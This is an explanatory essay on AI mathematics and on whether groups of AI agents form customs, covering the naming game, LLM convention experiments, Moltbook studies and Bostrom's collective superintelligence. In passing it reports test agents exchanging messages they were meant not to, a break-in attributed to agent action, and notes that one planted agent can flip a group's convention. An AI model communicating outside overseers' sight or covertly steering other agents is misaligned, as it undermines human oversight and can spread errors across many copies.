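The best defence is that cultural technologies have always produced results nobody had before. For most pairs of twenty-digit numbers, no one has ever written down the product, but the method taught in schools will find it. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human". Shalizi wrote that markets and scientific disciplines already do things no single mind could, but he did not know whether large models would. Mathematics suits this defence unusually well because its definitions, axioms and methods are already written down. People also posed the 4,000 problems and built the checker.

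This argument gives good reason to think that AI mathematics belongs to human culture, but little reason to think that the system behind it is not a mind. Human mathematicians also learn from books and work on problems that others posed, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Farrell and colleagues claim both that large models are part of culture and that they are not agents. The results of 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July are evidence against only the second claim. Shalizi answers that a prompt to "be an agent" only makes a model generate the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. But when that text consists of commands and a computer carries them out, the consequences are the same as if an agent had acted.

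Defenders can still make a narrower claim. Shalizi notes that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from the patterns of its training text. If they reward proofs that a checker accepts, the standard becomes validity rather than what people tend to write. Farrell and colleagues set aside possible future systems that are more like agents, so they could say their argument doesn't cover such a model. That would be consistent, but their view would then apply to fewer of the systems that prompt talk of a new level.

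Whether AI mathematics is a fifth rank or the start of a fourth arena depends largely on how well its readers can understand it. At a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised how AI companies were handling the results, and the Hindustan Times describes many of the papers as almost impenetrable to human minds. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has not released the proof, and five physicists are deciding what to do with it. Checking it at ten pages a day would take nearly four months. If mathematicians can reduce such proofs to ideas they can teach, the results will enter culture in the usual way. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops for that purpose.

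A result that no person can check by hand does not by itself create a new arena. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, with a computer checking nearly two thousand cases, and mathematicians eventually accepted the proof. They understood the theorem, why they wanted it and what the computer had checked. A stronger sign of a new arena would be a theorem that answered a question no person had asked, and that machines had proved from other machine-made theorems no person had read.

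## Societies of AI agents

A single language model can be part of human culture without having customs of its own, because customs belong to groups. But AI systems now work in groups. AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, can read and answer one another's messages and copy one another's methods. Durkheim asked whether human groups have ways of acting that outlive and constrain their members, and researchers can now ask the same about groups of AI agents.

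### Custom or imitation

Language models learned from text about human societies, so agents that start a church or elect a mayor may only be repeating what people have written about churches and mayors. If a thousand copies of one model all begin their messages with "Hello", that is weak evidence of a custom, because each copy would have written "Hello" on its own. The evidence would be stronger if identical copies, divided into separate groups, settled on "Hello" in some groups and "Greetings" in others.

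Three checks help to separate a new social structure from imitation:

- Does the group behave differently from its members on their own?
- Does the pattern bind newcomers, so that an agent that joins later has to adopt it?
- Does the pattern outlast the members who started it?

English passes all of these checks. A child raised alone would not speak it, immigrants to England have good reason to learn it, and it has outlived everyone who spoke it in 1800. Something far simpler than a language could also pass, such as a name that agents agree on for one object.

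### The naming game

A name is a convenient thing to study because almost any name will do, provided that others use it too. Luc Steels, who later co-wrote the paper on evolvable AI, was already studying in the 1990s how artificial agents could arrive at shared words. Baronchelli (2018), in *The emergence of consensus*, sets out the standard rules of what researchers now call the naming game. Each agent keeps a list of names for one object, and the list starts empty. At every turn, chance picks one agent to speak and another to listen. Then:

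1. The speaker says a name picked at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.
3. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it.

Here is a short run with four agents, A to D:

| Turn | Speaker and hearer | Name spoken | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
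| 1 | A to B | Ann (new) | Ann | Ann | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | Eve (new) | Ann | Ann | Eve | Eve |
| 3 | B to C | Ann | Ann | Ann | Eve, Ann | Eve |
| 4 | D to A | Eve | Ann, Eve | Ann | Eve, Ann | Eve |
| 5 | C to A | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann | Eve |
| 6 | A to D | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann | Eve, Ann |
| 7 | B to D | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann |

After turn 7 nothing can change, because every list holds the same single name. No agent was trying to bring all four into agreement, and each could see only its own list and the name it had just heard. The group settled on Ann by chance, because C had both names on its list at turn 5 and happened to say Ann. If it had said Eve, three of the four agents would have been left with only Eve, and the group would probably have settled on that name.

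An agent has to hear a new name at least twice before it drops its old one, as D did at turns 6 and 7. Baronchelli reports that in large groups where anyone can meet anyone, many names circulate for a long time and then one quickly takes over.

### People who had to name a face

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play a similar game online. In each round the computer paired the players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both players typed a name for it at the same time. A match earned each of them 50 cents and a mismatch cost each of them 25. Afterwards they saw only what their partner had typed. They did not know how many others were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

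In groups of 24 where any two players could meet, one name had spread to over 60 per cent of the players by round 12 and to all of them by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 also agreed on one name, and a group of 96 did so in about the same time as the smaller groups.

When each player could meet only four fixed neighbours, matches came early, and in some groups half the pairs were matching by round 4. But clusters of neighbours settled on different names, and none of these groups reached a common name before the game ended. On average, only a third of the players used the most popular name. Engineers decide which AI agents can communicate, so they influence whether one custom forms or several.

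A minority can also change a name that a group has settled on. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. After each group had agreed on a name, the researchers sent in accomplices who always typed a different one. Accomplices who made up 21 per cent of a group or less failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. When accomplices made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra accomplice turned failure into success.

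A simple calculation shows why a few more accomplices can make a large difference. Suppose each player uses whichever name most of their last twelve partners used, which is close to the rule that Centola and colleagues found players following. If 15 per cent of the group are accomplices, a given player has about a 0.07 per cent chance of having met them in at least seven of those twelve rounds. If 25 per cent are accomplices, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, twenty times as high. Each player who switches then makes the next switch more likely. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal threshold, since people outside a laboratory may be attached to their customs for reasons other than the experiment's payment of 50 cents a round.

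### The same game with language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced the people with language models. Each group had 24 copies of one model, and the "names" were letters from a list of ten. The instructions explained that a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50, and they listed the results of the agent's last five rounds, but they did not mention a group.

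Ashery and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With three of the four models, groups agreed on a name by round 15. Groups of Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed. The agents were probably not recalling an answer from their training text, because every letter they could choose as a name earned the same points and none was the right answer. Groups also agreed when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the letters with random strings.

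Groups also had preferences that single agents did not seem to have. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, close to the half expected by chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

M took over because of how agents responded to their first few rounds. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's. They treated the two letters alike until they had two mismatches in a row. At that point, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This gave M a 56 per cent share of choices by the third round. Each agent that switched to M then made other agents more likely to encounter it, until M became dominant.

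The individual agents had the bias from the start, but a test that asked each one to choose a letter with no history could not detect it. The result is a good example of weak emergence, because a forecaster who looked only at the second round would have wrongly predicted a win for Q, which was slightly ahead.

The strength of the bias varied by model. Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 groups in 36 and Claude groups in 26. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence of a bias in Claude for this pair of letters is weak.

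The researchers then added agents that always gave the other letter, as Centola and colleagues had done with accomplices. The table shows how many they needed to overturn a settled convention:

| Model | Agents in group | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5 per cent) | 1 (2 per cent) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42 per cent) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21 per cent) | 5 (21 per cent) |
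| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67 per cent) | 11 (46 per cent) |

Llama 3.1 groups that began by agreeing on Q drifted to M with no outside pressure. Llama 2 groups kept using M until dissenters made up two-thirds of the group. A single threshold such as 25 per cent would therefore be a poor guide to how many dissenters it takes to change a convention among AI agents, since the number depends on both the model and the convention.

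These groups clearly meet the test of behaving differently from single agents. They would probably bind newcomers too, because an agent that failed to match in its first round copied its partner's letter in the next about 97 per cent of the time. The pressure to match came from points that the experimenters awarded, but the same was true for Centola's players. It is less clear whether the conventions would outlast the groups' members, because the experimenters did not replace any agents during a run. However, each agent could look back only five rounds, and the group kept using a name after every agent had lost the record of how it arose.

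The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond to their histories differently. An agreed letter is also only a very small part of social structure, with no roles, no division of labour and no one assigned to enforce it.

### From Project Sid to Moltbook

In 2024 the company Altera ran Project Sid, which placed up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and build things. The agents took up different jobs, voted on tax rules and spread a religion. But the researchers had written the original tax law and given the religion to a few agents whose task was to preach it. The simulation therefore showed that agents could pass on and amend customs that people supplied, but not that they could start customs themselves.

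A much larger setting, Moltbook, opened in late January 2026. It is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote in forums while people look on. Within weeks it had about 2.6 million registered agents, and Reuters reported in March that Meta had acquired it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that researchers documented a lobster-themed religion, a manifesto and threads that criticised the agents' human operators. These events attracted a lot of attention, but they are weak evidence of a new social structure because people have written at length about religions, manifestos and criticism of those in charge.

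Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society*, looked for effects that imitation alone would not produce. They collected everything on the network up to 8 February, about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments. Fewer than 40,000 accounts had posted anything, and three accounts had written about a quarter of all the comments.

Researchers tested whether agents learned from approval. They took ten posts in a row by one agent and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. If approval mattered, the agent's next ten posts should have been more like the best three and less like the worst. On average they were not, and shuffling the scores at random hardly changed the result. After an agent commented on another agent's post, its next twenty posts were also no closer in meaning to that post than its previous twenty.

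Influence did not last either. Li and colleagues ranked the agents each day with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to attention from those who receive a lot of it themselves. A few agents stood out each day, but not the same ones. To look for shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations, such as the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

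On this evidence, Moltbook fails the checks that a single letter passed in the laboratory naming game. One likely reason is that agents in the naming game gained from matching their partners, while a Moltbook agent lost nothing by ignoring everyone. Li and colleagues saw coordination appear quickly where there were rewards, when thousands of posts began creating tokens similar to cryptocurrencies. Their data also cover only the network's first twelve days, too short a time for most human communities to develop lasting leaders. An unknown person who asked a busy forum for recommendations might also get few answers.

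Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *MoltNet*, they followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular forums and enforced them on others. The two studies may differ because they measured different things. An agent that reads a forum before posting there may copy its format without changing what it writes elsewhere. This conformity would not show up in the agent's general drift, which is what Li and colleagues measured.

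*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looks for signs of ordinary social life among the AI agents on Moltbook, such as agents that reply to each other repeatedly and conversations that continue beyond a single answer. It concludes that Moltbook is either a thin copy of human online behaviour or a kind of interaction very different from human conversation. The second possibility is hard to test until somebody describes what that interaction would look like.

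It is also unclear how much of this activity came from the agents themselves, though Li and colleagues assume that no people took part. Each agent's owner can write a file describing its character, and *Behavioral Determinants* reports that agents' behaviour depended mainly on this file and little on social feedback. The security company Wiz found a Moltbook database that exposed the agents' access keys, which would have let outsiders post in their names. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human intervention. The software behind many of the agents activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. None of the viral episodes traced in the paper began with a clearly autonomous agent.

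In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 test agents had been exchanging messages when they should have had no contact with one another. Agents need some way of exchanging information before they can develop a social structure, though exchanging messages does not by itself create one.

### Superintelligence as a society

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could be a single mind that thinks faster or better than ours. It could also be collective, made up of many lesser minds organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many very general fields. He imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

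A collective like this does best on work that its members can split up. Thousands of engineers can design an aircraft together because one team can test the wing while another tests the engine. A collective helps less with a problem that needs one person to hold every part in mind at once. Bostrom also thought that a collective might eventually become a single mind if its members became more and more closely integrated.

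His definition concerns performance, which is separate from level of complexity. A society of AI agents could far outperform any human organisation and still belong to the social level, unless it had regularities that no human society has.

Harré and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a group adds to its members. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, compare all the information processing in a group with the total that its members do separately. A group has collective intelligence to the extent that

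$$\text{Whole} - \sum \text{Parts} > 0$$

Suppose two agents each see one of two tossed coins and must say whether the coins match. Alone, neither can do better than guess, but if they share what they saw, they always know the answer. If collective intelligence is the knowledge a group gains by combining what its members know, a million agents that ignored one another would have none.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that intelligence itself grows through social life. It starts from the problem that a model can learn only from the data it has. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted the result, which helped lead to quantum physics. An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon finds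 a good routine, repeats it and stops learning.

Other agents can prevent this because they keep changing the world. A beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster loses every game and never finds out which of his moves were better than the others. If two beginners play each other, each wins about half the games, and every trick one learns is a new problem for the other. Cheetahs and their prey have made each other faster in the same way.

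Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that competition is not enough to keep producing new behavior. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, improving players tend to end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Imitation is also limited because copying is easier than inventing, and a group of copiers soon has nothing new to copy. They therefore emphasize major transitions, in which a group starts to regulate what its members do and learn. Human culture has kept building new inventions on old ones, and they think groups of AI agents with similar structure might do so too.

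They acknowledged that the methods then available for training many agents together still failed at this. Mathematics in 2026 complicates their starting point, because a model can use a proof checker to find out whether a new idea is right, without any society around it. But most subjects have no such checker. People have to try out a new treaty or a new kind of school to learn whether it works, so the argument for social learning is stronger there.

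They also point out that parts often become simpler after a major transition, because simple parts are easier to control, even though clever ones are useful. This adds a reason for Rainey's worry that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and the same reasoning would apply to AI agents.

James Evans, one of the four social scientists who called large models a cultural technology, wrote *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026) with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They expect superintelligence to resemble a city, in which people and many specialised AI systems work together in changing combinations, rather than one enormous mind. Such a city would need institutions, so they want AI agents to have checks and balances like those that organisations and markets provide. They also argue that reasoning models already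 work through internal debates, in which different voices object and check one another.

Of these pictures of superintelligence, the city comes closest to a level above culture. But it is a forecast of how well such a mixture could work, and people have combined specialists in cities, firms and markets for thousands of years. The internal debates are also a limited precedent, because the same model generates every voice.

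### When the members are copies

The value of a group depends on how its members differ. Suppose 25 agents vote on a question and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the majority will be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

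Real copies fall between these extremes. They can have different instructions and memories, and chance affects their answers, but they share some errors from training. Suppose that every copy has the same misconception on one question in five, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of many copies is almost always right on the other questions but always wrong where they share the misconception, so even a million voters cannot do better than 80 per cent. Agreement among a million copies can therefore be only slightly better evidence than one copy's answer.

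Human groups share errors too. Doctors believed in bloodletting for centuries, and schools and newspapers can give millions of people the same mistaken idea. But people differ in upbringing, interests and experience, and usually some of them doubt what the rest believe. A million agents running on one model vary less, unless the company that runs them deliberately makes them different.

Copies of an agent are much more useful when something outside the group can check their answers. If a thousand agents try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, a proof checker will pick out the valid proof, even if all the others made the same mistake. Agents that write software can check their work by running tests. Shared mistakes are most dangerous in areas such as medical advice or company strategy, where a wrong answer may look right for years and the reviewers may be copies of the agents they review.

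Adding people to a group of AI agents does not necessarily restore variety of views. Harré and colleagues warn that language models can reduce the range of views in human groups and create an illusion of consensus. If every member of a committee asks the same chatbot for advice before a meeting, they may arrive with the same opinion and each mistake the others' agreement for independent support.

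In the naming game, one stubborn agent was also enough to overturn a convention in a group of 48 copies of Llama 3, so a person who controlled that agent could have changed the whole group's behaviour. Groups that mix different models might resist better, because the models may be biased towards different letters, or such groups might fail to agree at all. Ashery and colleagues tested only groups made up of a single model, and suggested that later experiments test mixtures of models, and of models and people.
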